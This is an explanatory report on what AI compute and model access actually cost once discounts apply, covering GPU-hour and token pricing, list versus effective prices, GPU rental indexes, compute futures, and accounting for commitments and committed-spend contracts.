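# Measuring the true cost of AI computing and model access when prices are discounted

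## How AI computing and model access are sold and priced

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence buy two main things from outside suppliers: time on specialised computer chips, and access to models trained by others. Sellers publish prices for both, but many large customers pay less because they have negotiated a lower rate, committed to buying a set amount, or received credits or investment from the seller. The published price is a weak guide to what a customer spent, and a weaker one to what the seller spent or what the customer could do with the purchase. Estimating any of these from the published price requires some knowledge of which units sellers bill for and on what terms.

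### Renting chips by the hour

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Cloud companies rent them out by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU, or a similar AI chip, rented or run for one hour.

Sellers usually rent out whole machines, so customers have to work out the price per GPU. *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, a price list from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives a rate of $761.904 an hour for a system of 72 linked GPUs, or $10.582 per GPU-hour. The customer gets that per-GPU price only by keeping the whole machine busy. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, notes that CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in GPUs, rents many of its machines eight GPUs at a time. A customer whose job needs three still pays for eight, so each GPU-hour of useful work costs about 2.7 times the listed rate.

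The price of the same chip also depends on the terms of sale. On-demand customers pay by the hour without a commitment; CoreWeave describes this as a best-effort top-up when capacity is free. Interruptible, or spot, time costs up to 60 per cent less at CoreWeave, according to CloudZero, but the provider can take the chips back. It suits work that can stop and restart cleanly, such as experiments. Reserved time guarantees the chips for a term and suits constant demand. CoreWeave also sells flex reservations, which combine a low standing charge to hold the capacity with a usage charge while the machines run.

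A reservation fixes the price of computing before the customer uses it. AWS charges the full fee for a Capacity Block on the day of booking, at that day's rate, even if the rate changes before the block starts. A GPU-hour used in December may therefore have been bought at a September price, which is one of the difficulties for indexes that try to track GPU prices.

### Paying for a model by the token

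Many customers use AI models without renting chips. Their software sends a request through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one company's programs use another's, and a model on the seller's computers returns an answer. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) divide sellers into creators, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models; inference providers, such as Microsoft Azure, which run trained models for customers; and aggregators, such as OpenRouter, which offer many providers' models through one account. A company may do more than one of these jobs.

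Sellers measure the use of AI models in tokens, which are small units of text, code or image data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says on its *Pricing* page that a token in English is roughly four characters or three-quarters of a word. Sellers charge separately for input (the request and any accompanying documents) and output (what the model writes). Output usually costs more, because the model produces it step by step but can read a prompt in a single pass. Demirer and colleagues also list reasoning tokens, which some models generate while working through a problem before answering, and cached tokens, which the seller has already processed and stored.

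Anthropic gives an example bill for a one-hour coding session on its Claude Opus 5 model. The total is 70.5 cents, made up of 25 cents for 50,000 input tokens at $5 per million, 37.5 cents for 15,000 output tokens at $25 per million, and 8 cents for running time. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, they cost a tenth of the normal rate, and the bill for the same work drops by about a quarter, to 52.5 cents.

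Other adjustments are just as large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists standard rates of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. These rates halve if the customer can wait for the answer and double for faster service. Once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, OpenAI also doubles the input rate for the entire request, so a prompt of 270,000 tokens costs $2.70 and one of 280,000 costs $5.60. OpenAI charges 10 cents per million input tokens for its small GPT-6 Luna model, a hundredth of the Astra rate, so estimating cost from a token count requires knowing both the model and the terms of service.

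Heavy users do not always have to pay by the token. Under OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, enterprise customers buy a set number of tokens per minute in advance, on one version of one model, for at least 30 days, much like reserving GPUs. Subscriptions charge a flat fee and set a usage limit. Anthropic lets subscribers on its more expensive plans use up to half of their weekly limit on its Fable models and sells them usage credits beyond that, while subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan need credits for any Fable use. Enterprise agreements often still charge by the token but change the rate. OpenAI charges these customers its published rates, less any discount in their contracts.

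When a customer buys a model through a cloud company's marketplace, the bill may not show the discount. For Claude bought this way from AWS or Microsoft, Anthropic prices the usage at standard rates, subtracts any negotiated discount, and converts the remainder into "Claude Consumption Units" at a fixed one cent each. With a hypothetical 20 per cent discount, $1,000 of usage at standard rates appears on the AWS bill only as 80,000 units at $0.01. A reader who does not know the rule would think the customer paid full price for less usage. When the cloud company runs the model itself, as on Amazon's Bedrock service, it does its own billing, and OpenAI warns that its models may cost a different amount there.

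### One purchase, measured several ways

Suppose a laboratory rents GPUs for a year. All the numbers that follow are illustrative.

The cloud company advertises $4.00 per GPU-hour. This is the *list price*, the price a seller publishes before any discount. FOCUS's *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (2026), a common format for cloud bills that an industry group maintains, calls it a "suggested" price, and the definition doesn't require that anyone pay it. Microsoft notes that people sometimes call it the market price. That name is misleading when large buyers pay less.

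The laboratory negotiates a 10 per cent discount, which brings the *contracted price* to $3.60 per GPU-hour. This is the list price less the discounts that one customer has negotiated, before commitment discounts. The laboratory then commits to buying 100,000 GPU-hours a month for twelve months, which lowers the rate to $2.40, and it pays the full $2.88 million in January. *Billed cost* is the amount invoiced for a period, regardless of when the use occurs. The laboratory's billed cost is therefore $2.88 million in January and nothing in February, although the chips run in both months.

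The laboratory ends up using only 80,000 hours a month. Its *effective price* is everything it gives up, after all discounts and with prepayments spread over time, divided by the units it actually uses. One month's share of the payment is $240,000, so the effective price is $3.00 an hour, a saving of 25 per cent instead of the advertised 40 per cent. In real contracts, most of the difficulty lies in spreading the payment (amortisation) and counting only the hours used (utilisation).

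The FOCUS billing format has a column with nearly the same name, and the two are easy to confuse. FOCUS data lists the laboratory's monthly "effective cost" as $192,000 for used hours and, separately, $48,000 for unused hours. Dividing only the $192,000 by the hours used gives $2.40 an hour, which leaves out the cost of the unused hours. The column also includes only billed amounts, so it omits anything else the customer gave up, such as shares.

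*Resource cost* is what the provider spends on chips, power, buildings and staff to deliver a unit. Suppose the provider spends $1.80 on every GPU-hour it holds ready, and it holds 100,000 hours a month for the laboratory. If it cannot rent the laboratory's idle hours to anyone else, it spends $180,000 a month to deliver 80,000 useful hours, or $2.25 each. The laboratory's invoice does not show this cost, and the billing format has no column for it.

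The *list-equivalent value* of the purchase is $3.84 million, which is 960,000 hours at the advertised rate of $4.00 an hour. An outsider who knew only those two numbers would report this figure and overstate the payment by a third.

### What sellers get for a discount

Sellers rarely lower a price for nothing, and the return they want determines how a discount should enter a calculation.

| Discount | What the customer receives | What the seller gets |
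|---|---|---|
| Negotiated | A lower rate under its own contract | A large account that might have gone elsewhere |
| Commitment | A lower rate for a promised quantity or spend | Predictable revenue, sometimes cash in advance |
| Batch | Cheaper tokens for work that can wait | Freedom to run the work when machines are free |
| Cached input | A low rate for text the seller has already processed | Less computing to do |
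| Promotional | A lower price for a limited time | Trial use, and customers won from rivals |
| Free tier | A small allowance at no charge | New users who may pay later |
| Bundle | Several products for one price | Sales the customer might not have made separately |
| Credit | A balance to spend with that seller | A customer who builds on its service |
| Equity | Investment, or cheaper supply in exchange for shares | A stake in the customer, often with a long supply deal |

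Some of these discounts are hardly concessions. Demirer and colleagues explain that cached tokens are cheap because the seller skips the recomputation, so a customer with a large cache discount may cost the provider less to serve and not reduce its margin. Deals involving shares are harder to account for. Demirer and colleagues note that Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic and that Anthropic named AWS its primary training partner. It is impossible to tell from a price list how much of Anthropic's spending on AWS is an ordinary purchase and how much is Amazon's own money coming back.

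A researcher who copies a price from a website may record a temporary promotional rate. Anthropic's formal rate card, *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), excludes promotional prices from the list price. OpenAI offered a promotional rate on GPT-5.6 Sol that it guaranteed only until 21 November 2026.

Some sellers offer discounts in exchange for data. OpenAI halves the token rates on a customised version of its o4-mini model for customers who share their data, from $4 to $2 per million input tokens and from $16 to $8 per million output tokens. OpenRouter gives a 1 per cent discount to customers who let it count their calls in its public rankings. A full effective price would include the value of that data to the customer, which is usually hard to estimate.

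### Three questions behind one spending figure

What the buyer paid, what resources the work used and what the buyer could do as a result are three separate matters, though people often quote an AI budget as if it settled all of them. The effective price and the billed cost relate to what the buyer paid. The resources used are chip time, electricity and the provider's costs, and a token bill is a poor record of them, since FOCUS describes tokens as a meter "not tied to hardware". The buyer's capability access is what it can get AI systems to do, given the models, quantities, settings and permissions available to it.

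Three hypothetical Anthropic customers show that the one that spends the most may not use the most tokens or have access to the most restricted model. All pay the list prices of 31 August 2026, when Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and half as much for batch work. (The newer Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40.) A software company sends Fable one billion input tokens in a month, receives 200 million output tokens, and pays $20,000. A data company uses 50% more tokens but pays $15,000 at batch rates because it can wait for its answers. A security laboratory uses a fifth as many tokens as the software company and pays $4,000, but it has permission to use Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to a limited group.

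The software company paid the most. The data company probably used the most computing, if a token takes similar work in each case. The laboratory spent the least but could do the most in security research. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic routes many cybersecurity and biology requests to less capable models when its safeguards flag them, and security teams have to apply for the advanced abilities of the Mythos models. Discounts don't explain the laboratory's advantage, because Mythos and Fable had the same price. This matters wherever a law uses a spending threshold to identify the most capable developers.

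### Who can see a negotiated price

List prices are mostly for customers who are too small to bargain. CoreWeave shows "Contact sales" instead of an hourly price for its GB300 systems. For long reservations, CloudZero found that CoreWeave publishes a maximum discount of 60 per cent but no table of rates. Google Cloud, by contrast, publishes its commitment discounts in full. CloudZero's account is a vendor's blog post and shows no contracts, but the absence of a rate table is easy to check. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case, and AWS customers can see a private offer only by signing in to the account that received it.

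Confidentiality clauses are common because sellers and customers both have reasons to keep negotiated rates private. If a seller published one customer's rate, other customers would ask for the same rate. The customer's rivals could also use it to estimate the customer's costs and the scale of its plans.

Few people know the discounted price a customer pays. The customer's finance staff can see it beside the list price if the seller supplies bills in the FOCUS format. Auditors can see the contract, as can investors or lenders to whom one of the parties chooses to show it, and a court or regulator that can demand documents. AWS receives Anthropic's hourly unit counts with the discount already applied, but it may still know the terms because the private offer passes through its marketplace.

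Outside researchers work with posted prices. Demirer and colleagues collected them from OpenRouter for several hundred models. They found that prices changed in 1.8 per cent of weekly observations for closed models, which customers can use only through the creator or its chosen partners, and in 5.5 per cent for open-source models, which any provider can download and serve. Private discounts on closed models could have changed a great deal over the same months without appearing in the data.

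## Finding the market price of computing power

The size of a discount depends on what the buyer's price is compared with. The laboratory in the earlier example reserved GPU-hours for a year at $2.40 each, 40 per cent below its cloud company's list price of $4.00. Suppose the chips were Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and the contract dated from March 2026. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that a one-year H100 contract cost about $2.35 an hour that month. The laboratory therefore paid about 2 per cent more than the market price, despite its 40 per cent discount from the list price.

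This comparison uses the $2.40 rate rather than the laboratory's $3.00 effective price because the market price of reserved hours does not depend on how fully a buyer uses them.

Several companies publish GPU rental indexes, which combine many prices for one chip into a single figure. The indexes cover different sellers and kinds of deal, so the same rental price can be below one index and above another.

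### Building an index from price quotes

*CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) gives every step and threshold for one index of computing prices, and so shows the choices that anyone building such an index has to make. CF Benchmarks, a London company that administers reference prices, dated the rules 28 July 2026 and labelled them a draft that its oversight body had not approved.

1. **Define the product.** The unit is one H100 in its SXM form, the version that sits on a shared server board with other GPUs, rented on demand. Interruptible and reserved prices do not count.
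2. **Choose the sellers.** The panel has fifteen, including RunPod, Vast.ai, Lambda and Nebius. CF Benchmarks leaves out the hyperscalers, the largest general-purpose cloud companies, such as AWS and Microsoft.
3. **Clean the quotes.** Every hour CF Benchmarks collects posted prices, divides the price of a multi-GPU machine by its number of GPUs and deletes duplicate listings. If it can't refresh a quote, it keeps the old one for up to 24 hours.
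4. **Remove outliers.** CF Benchmarks averages each seller's quotes. It drops a seller whose average has moved more than 33 per cent since the last accepted figure, and then any seller more than 60 per cent away from the panel's median. A dropped seller returns once it is within 30 per cent of the median.
5. **Set the weights.** Every remaining quote counts equally, but CF Benchmarks caps each seller at 25 per cent of the total and spreads the excess over the other sellers in proportion to their quotes.
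6. **Publish.** The index is the weighted average. If fewer than five sellers remain, CF Benchmarks repeats the previous figure.

Weighting alone can change the index substantially. Suppose five sellers pass the checks. The largest posts ten quotes at $2.00, and the others post four at $2.60, three at $3.00, two at $3.20 and one at $3.50. The plain average of the 20 quotes is $2.47. The largest seller has half the quotes, so the cap cuts its weight from 50 to 25 per cent. The weight of every other quote rises by half, which brings the index to $2.70. The seller with four quotes ends up with 30 per cent of the weight, above the cap, because CF Benchmarks applies the cap only once.

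The index's rules do not adjust for location, or for the processors, memory and networking that come with the GPU. A machine in an expensive region counts as much as one in a cheap region, so the index can rise when cheap listings disappear, even if no seller has changed a price. The rules also do not weight a quote by the number of chips offered at that price, or require that anyone has rented at it.

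The outlier rule is meant to catch typing errors, but it can also hide the first real sign of a price rise. SemiAnalysis observes that providers usually hold an on-demand price fixed for a long time and then move it sharply up or down. If one seller raises its average price by 36 per cent, from $2.50 to $3.40, while the others stay at $2.50, the rule removes that seller from the index until the median reaches about $2.62.

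### Posted prices and signed contracts

Silicon Data, a data company backed by the trading firm DRW, also tracks the on-demand market. *Compute Futures*, a page by the American futures exchange operator CME Group, describes Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes as measures of hourly on-demand rental cost outside the hyperscalers. (The B200 is a newer Nvidia chip.) The page does not explain which sellers Silicon Data uses, how it weights them or how it treats outliers, and a customer would need to know those rules before relying on a difference of a few cents.

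SemiAnalysis bases its H100 index on one-year contracts. Each month it asks more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers about contract prices and calculates the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It then checks the range against transaction data and a few deals it arranges itself. Its one-year price rose 38 per cent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

According to SemiAnalysis, most GPU rental by value happens under contracts of six months or longer, at privately negotiated prices. Posted rates often lag behind contract prices. In early 2026, providers had also run out of on-demand capacity for every type of GPU, so it might have been impossible to rent at a posted price.

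Outsiders cannot inspect the survey answers, and SemiAnalysis does not explain how it weighs a contract for 10,000 GPUs against one for 64. SemiAnalysis also helps arrange rentals and sells the more detailed data, which gives it good access to the market and a commercial interest in it.

A third method uses records of completed deals. Compute Desk (2026), a company that builds financial infrastructure for trading computing power, says it calculates its daily indexes from verified private transactions for bulk reserved capacity. In principle, these transactions are the best evidence of what large customers pay. The indexes' accuracy depends largely on how many deals Compute Desk sees and whether they resemble the deals it doesn't see.

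### Why prices for one chip can differ eightfold

Price comparisons for the same chip have ranged from about $0.94 an hour on a marketplace to about $7.40 at the largest clouds. Neither figure appears in CF Benchmarks' rules, CME Group's contract notices or SemiAnalysis's report, so both are best treated as rough. The gap is probably so wide because customers get different things at the two prices.

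The terms of sale could explain the lowest prices in the range. CoreWeave discounts interruptible time by up to 60 per cent, and a discount of that size would bring $2.35 down to $0.94. A marketplace may also list an older server, a slower version of the chip or a machine that the marketplace's operator has not verified.

The remaining gap, from $2.35 to $7.40, is about threefold. A hyperscaler's on-demand customers pay for the freedom to leave at any hour, and often for a wider set of services around the chip. The on-demand rate is also a list price, and SemiAnalysis warns that buyers may not be paying posted prices at all. Interruptible capacity can be expensive too. SemiAnalysis reported that during the shortage, customers competed to pay $14 an hour for each B200 on AWS's spot market.

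Contract dates also make prices harder to compare. SemiAnalysis found that some customers were renewing H100 contracts in early 2026 at exactly the rate they had signed two or three years before. One tracker may report a price negotiated last week, while another reports a price from an old agreement that is still running.

Under CF Benchmarks' draft rules, an index includes a seller only if its average price is between 40 and 160 per cent of the panel's median, so the highest average in the index can be at most four times the lowest. A seller averaging $0.94 passes only if the median is $2.35 or less, and one averaging $7.40 passes only if the median is at least $4.63. No single hour's index could include both, so the rule removes the eightfold gap by excluding at least one of these sellers, and the resulting market price depends on which sellers remain.

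### Futures contracts on GPU prices

A futures contract fixes the price now for a trade at a later date. If a liquid market in GPU futures existed, it would provide a public price for computing power months ahead, which surveys and lists of quotes cannot provide.

CME Group planned to start a futures market for computing power on 5 October 2026. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) specifies one contract for the H100 and one for the B200, each covering 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for an average month. CME Group would offer contracts for 36 consecutive months and settle them in cash against the Silicon Data indexes, so nobody would deliver chips.

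If a company buys one contract at $2.50 and the index settles at $3.00, the company receives 730 times 50 cents, or $365, which helps pay for a more expensive rental. If the index settles at $2.00, the company pays $365. Covering the laboratory's 100,000 GPU-hours a month would take 137 contracts.

Futures protect a company only if their index moves with the price the company pays. If posted on-demand prices stay flat while one-year contract prices rise from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, as they did in SemiAnalysis's index, a company that signs a new contract for 100,000 hours a month pays $65,000 a month more. Futures tied to the on-demand prices would pay it nothing.

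CME Group's computing power futures had not begun trading by early December 2026. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), told CME Group on 21 September that it was extending its review to 9 November, according to *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports, citing the Financial Times, that the CFTC then extended the review by at least another 60 days, which puts the earliest start in 2027.

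Compute Desk announced on 3 December 2026 that futures on the H100, H200, B200 and B300 were available on a rival European market, a trading venue regulated in Cyprus and open only to professional members. The futures settle in cash against Compute Desk's indexes of reserved capacity, so they should suit a company with a long contract better than futures settled against an on-demand index would. Compute Desk gave no trading volumes, and the quoted prices are weak evidence until there is enough trading to show that buyers and sellers take them seriously.

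It is less clear whether the prediction market Kalshi already offers a third product. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that CME Group's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, complained in August that Kalshi already offered something similar. But in November 聯合新聞網 listed Kalshi among the companies that had announced plans for such products.

The CFTC's doubts apply to GPU benchmarks generally. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the agency took the preliminary view that private deals account for most of the market's value and that a few dominant companies may be able to influence prices. It asked whether a provider could manipulate an index by changing a posted rate or by moving capacity onto or off a venue that the index covers, and whether exchanges should offer contracts that settle on data the agency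 cannot check. The agency had received more than 100 responses by late October, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026).

Under CF Benchmarks' thresholds, a seller with a quarter of the weight, whose prices start level with the median and the index, could raise its posted prices by 33 per cent in one hour without failing a check. This would lift the index by about 8 per cent. A further 20 per cent rise an hour later would bring the seller almost to the 60 per cent limit and lift the index by about 15 per cent in all. The seller would not have to rent out any chips at the new prices. CF Benchmarks could intervene, but it reserves human judgement for extraordinary circumstances.

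An index of signed deals is harder to move this way because someone has to agree to each price. But outsiders can't check it as easily, since the deals are private.

### Official price statistics

The US producer price index measures the prices that American companies receive for what they sell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles it from a regular survey of companies and aims to collect net transaction prices, so a discount that a cloud company gives on a surveyed service should lower the index.

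In practice, a discount enters the bureau's data only if the company reports it. If a company submits its published rate because that is easier, the bureau records the list price, whatever customers pay. The bureau also tries to follow the same service on the same terms from month to month, so if a customer moves from on-demand rental to a three-year reservation, the customer's hourly cost may halve while both surveyed prices stay the same.

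The error from using list prices matters most when discounts are changing. Suppose a cloud company keeps its list price at $4.00 per GPU-hour but its average discount widens from 20 to 40 per cent, so the price customers pay falls from $3.20 to $2.40. Its sales rise from 100 million to 150 million GPU-hours, and its revenue rises from $320 million to $360 million. Because the list price has not changed, a statistician who adjusts revenue with an index of list prices would conclude that output grew by 12.5 per cent, when it grew by 50 per cent. In a shortage, when sellers withdraw discounts without changing their list prices, the same method overstates growth.

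Even an accurate producer price index can't serve as a benchmark for one buyer's discount, because it tracks price changes from a base period, not dollars per GPU-hour. The official category for cloud computing is also too broad, since it includes data processing and web hosting.

### Matching the benchmark to the question

A good benchmark is the price the same buyer could have got from another seller for the same chip on the same terms, on the day it signed the contract. A law that values computing "at market prices" leaves the choice of buyer, seller, chip, terms and date open unless it specifies them.

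| Question | Suitable benchmark | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Did a customer get a good one-year rate? | One-year contracts for that chip in the month of signing | The seller's list price |
| What would extra GPUs cost this week? | On-demand quotes from sellers with chips available | An index of long contracts |
| Did an AI company get a good five-year deal? | Other deals of similar size, length and date | An index of one-year contracts |
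| Are cloud prices rising across the economy? | The producer price index, with a check on how it handles discounts | Posted rates for one chip |

Prices are hardest to find for the biggest buyers. SemiAnalysis found that AI laboratories dominate contracts of four to five years, often for tens of thousands of GPUs. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract with the provider and resells the capacity to the laboratory. The hourly price is then private, but an outsider can estimate it by dividing the deal's announced value by the number of GPU-hours.

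Suppose a company agrees to pay $6.57 billion for 50,000 GPUs over five years. If all the chips are available from the first day and run every hour, they supply 2.19 billion GPU-hours at $3.00 each. If the seller installs them evenly over the first year, the total falls to 1.97 billion hours and the price rises to $3.33. An outsider who doesn't know the delivery schedule can therefore misjudge the hourly price by 10 per cent, even before considering what else the contract includes.

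If a discount appears or vanishes when the analyst switches between reputable indexes, the indexes are probably measuring different terms of sale. The laboratory's $2.40 rate is 41 per cent above SemiAnalysis's figure for October 2025 and 2 per cent above its figure for March 2026, so a benchmark from the wrong month can be as misleading as one for the wrong chip. An index that stays flat while customers report that they can't find GPUs is probably following posted prices. A discount of 60 per cent or more against an on-demand index may mean that the buyer accepted interruptible or older machines. Whether the index's panel includes the buyer's supplier also matters. An AWS customer who uses an index that excludes hyperscalers is comparing two kinds of seller, and part of any price difference will reflect the services that came with the chips.

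## Working out the effective price under a commitment

The laboratory in the earlier example paid an effective price of $3.00 per GPU-hour on a $2.40 contract because it left a fifth of its hours idle. Two customers with identical contracts can therefore pay different prices for each hour they use.

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 GPUs for a year. The cloud provider's list price is $3.00 per GPU-hour, and the customer's contracted price is $2.70. The customer commits to paying for all 1,000 GPUs around the clock, which lowers the rate to $1.80. A year has 8,760 hours, so the customer buys 8.76 million GPU-hours for $15.77 million, paid in advance. It uses 90 per cent of those hours.

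### From the invoice to the effective price

The calculation starts with the contract and the usage records. The contract sets the rate, the quantity, the dates and the penalty for using too little. In version 1.4 of the FOCUS billing standard, published in June 2026, the cost and usage dataset has a row for every charge, and the contract commitment dataset lists the customer's commitments. Identifiers common to both let an analyst match a charge to the commitment that covers it. The analyst can check the totals against the invoice dataset. List prices also need checking, because a single provider can publish three conflicting versions of its pricing data, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in *Walmart turns to FOCUS to simplify multi-cloud and AI cost accountability*.

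The analyst then separates the negotiated discount from the commitment discount. The customer gets the first 30 cents off whether or not it commits, so only the drop from $2.70 to $1.80, a third of the contracted price, comes from the commitment. A seller can truthfully advertise 40 per cent off, but a customer that attributes the whole 40 per cent to the commitment will overestimate what it saves by committing.

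The next step is to amortise the $15.77 million prepayment, which comes to $43,200 a day over the year. Karl Kraft, a software engineering manager at Walmart who contributes to FOCUS, gave SiliconANGLE a smaller example, in which a $30,000 monthly charge appears in the effective cost column as $1,000 a day, alongside the teams that used it.

The term should run from the day the chips become available, not the day of signing. If the provider delivers a month late and does not extend the contract, the customer gets about 8.03 million hours for the same money. Each hour then costs $1.96, even if the customer uses them all.

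Paying early also has a cost, which the FOCUS columns leave out. If the customer's cost of capital is 8 per cent a year, prepaying $15.77 million is equivalent to paying about $16.46 million in monthly instalments, which adds about 9 cents to the price of each hour used.

The fourth step is to assign the cost of unused capacity. FOCUS data labels this capacity "Unused" in a status column, so an analyst can calculate its cost, which here is 876,000 hours at $1.80, or $1.58 million. The standard does not specify who should bear that cost, and either of two rules is defensible. Suppose one team asked for 600 GPUs and kept them all busy, and another asked for 400 and used 75 per cent of the hours. If the company spreads the idle cost over all used hours, both teams pay $2.00 per used hour. If each team pays for its own idle hours, the first pays $1.80 and the second pays $2.40, which is 20 per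 cent more than it would pay under the first rule.

The last step is division. The customer paid $15.77 million and used 7.88 million hours, so its effective price is $2.00. The four FOCUS cost columns give these totals for the year:

| Cost column | Total for the year | Per hour used |
|---|---:|---:|
| List cost of the hours used | $23.65 million | $3.00 |
| Contracted cost of the hours used | $21.29 million | $2.70 |
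| Effective cost of the hours used | $14.19 million | $1.80 |
| Effective cost of the unused hours | $1.58 million | $0.20 |
| Billed cost | $15.77 million | $2.00 |

Over the full term, billed cost and total effective cost are equal. An analyst who overlooks the unused row will calculate a saving of $7.10 million against the contracted price, instead of the correct $5.52 million.

### Utilisation and break-even

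With the payment fixed, the effective price is the committed rate divided by utilisation.

| Share of hours used | Effective price | Compared with the $2.70 contracted price |
|---:|---:|---|
| 100% | $1.80 | 33% lower |
| 90% | $2.00 | 26% lower |
| 80% | $2.25 | 17% lower |
| 67% | $2.70 | Equal |
| 50% | $3.60 | 33% higher |

The break-even point is the share of committed hours a customer must use for the commitment to match the cost of renting by the hour. It equals the committed rate divided by the price the customer would otherwise pay, which here is $1.80 divided by $2.70, or 67 per cent. If the customer uses less than that, renting by the hour would have been cheaper. Using the $3.00 list price instead gives a break-even point of 60 per cent, which makes the commitment look better than it is, because this customer would never have paid the list price. If another seller offered the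 same chips on flexible terms at $2.35, the break-even point would rise to 77 per cent.

High average utilisation can hide a commitment that is too large. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 GPUs run all year and the other 200 run half the time. Overall utilisation is 90 per cent, well above break-even, but each hour used on those 200 costs $3.60. If the customer had committed to 800 for $12.61 million and rented the remaining 876,000 hours at $2.70 for $2.37 million, the total would have been $14.98 million. That is $788,000 less, and the effective price is $1.90. This only works if the seller has chips to rent when the customer needs them, and SemiAnalysis found that sellers did not in early 2026. In that case, the extra cost of the larger commitment pays for assured supply.

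That smaller commitment would have a utilisation of 100 per cent and a coverage of 89 per cent, where coverage is the share of the customer's use that gets the committed rate. A customer that commits to very little can have full utilisation but low coverage, so utilisation alone is not enough to tell whether the customer could save more by committing to more. Calculating coverage fairly requires knowing which charges would have qualified for a commitment, and FOCUS data can identify them.

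Utilisation figures are also easy to inflate. A commitment normally counts as used when it covers a machine that is switched on, even if the machine is idle. If the chips are switched on for 90 per cent of the year and computing for 80 per cent of that time, the price of a busy hour is $2.50. Staff may also fill idle machines with jobs that nobody would have paid $2.70 an hour to run. Running those jobs makes sense once the company has paid for the chips, because an extra hour costs it almost nothing, but counting them as use makes the original commitment look like a better decision than it was.

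### Promises to spend across many services

Many cloud customers commit to spending a sum of money instead of buying a number of GPU-hours. Suppose a customer agrees to spend $20 million in a year on any of a cloud company's services and gets 15 per cent off all of them. At the discounted prices, it uses $12 million of GPU time and $4 million of storage and databases. The contract requires a shortfall payment, or true-up, so the customer pays the remaining $4 million at the end of the year.

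The customer has paid $20 million for services with a list price of $18.8 million, or 6 per cent more than list price, despite its 15 per cent discount.

The GPUs have no single effective price, because the shortfall belongs to the whole contract. The list price is $3.00 an hour, the discounted rate is $2.55, and the customer used 4.71 million GPU-hours. If the analyst divides the shortfall in proportion to spending, the GPUs' share is $3 million and they cost $3.19 an hour. If the GPU team met its forecast and the database team did not, $2.55 is a fairer figure. If the GPU team caused the whole shortfall, the price is $3.40. A careful report gives the proportional figure along with the range of $2.55 to $3.40.

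Below the minimum, extra use is free. The customer could have run another $1 million of experiments in December without raising its total payment, although its usage records would show a $1 million charge. A study that adds up usage charges would include that charge even though it did not change what the customer paid.

Commitments in dollars and in hours also carry different risks when prices change. If GPU prices halve, the company with 1,000 reserved chips keeps paying $1.80. A customer with a spending commitment may get the lower price, but must find a use for twice as many hours to reach its minimum.

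Some contracts allow rollover, which carries an unused balance into the next period. If the customer can use its $4 million the following year, on top of that year's minimum, the first year's GPU price goes back to $2.55. If it expects to use only half, it should treat $2 million as lost, which makes the price $2.87. The first year's price is provisional until the balance is spent or expires. A company that books the whole balance as an asset is assuming its usage will grow enough to spend it.

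Early exit needs a similar calculation. Suppose the company with 1,000 GPUs can leave after six months by paying 30 per cent of what it would still owe, and has used 90 per cent of the hours so far. Its costs so far are $7.88 million and the exit fee is $2.37 million, so if it leaves, its effective price for the half-year is $2.60 per hour used. Leaving saves $5.52 million after the fee, enough to rent 2.04 million hours at the contracted price. Leaving is therefore cheaper if the company expects to need fewer than 47 per cent of the remaining hours. This threshold is lower than the original 67 per cent because the exit fee reduces the saving from leaving.

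### How spending discounts affect the choice of supplier

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined committed-spend discounts in its investigation of cloud services, which ended in July 2025. The concern was that a discount on everything a customer buys from one cloud company would discourage the customer from buying elsewhere. The CMA concluded that these agreements were not harming competition. It did find problems with the fees customers pay to move data out of a cloud, and with Microsoft's terms for using its software on rival clouds.

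Whether such a discount shuts out rivals depends on its size and on how much of the customer's spending a rival could realistically win. Suppose a customer buys services with a list price of $10 million and gets 10 per cent off for keeping all of it with one seller, so it pays $9 million. A rival wants to supply $2 million of those services. If the customer moves them, it loses the discount and pays the full $8 million for the rest. The rival must then charge $1 million or less, at least 50 per cent below the list price, for the customer to pay no more in total than before.

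The rival needs to offer a discount equal to the original discount divided by the share of spending it can compete for. If the original discount is 5 per cent and the rival can compete for a fifth of spending, it needs to offer 25 per cent. If the original discount is 10 per cent and half the spending is open to competition, it needs to offer 20 per cent. The rival can offer less if the contract reduces the original discount in stages instead of withdrawing it all at once.

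The CMA's conclusion fits a market where such discounts are modest or rivals can compete for much of the business. It predates the largest commitments by AI companies and provides little evidence about them. Anthropic signed its agreement with Microsoft in November 2025 and its agreements with Google and Amazon the following spring.

### Headline commitments and firm obligations

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 put its computing contracts on public record. The company filed its prospectus on 26 October and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. Early coverage valued the computing deals at up to $807 billion, a total Anthropic had not published. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) attributed the figure to a MarketWatch estimate, while The Indian Express (2026) attributed it to a New York Times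 tally. Both articles noted that the figure included spending that might never happen.

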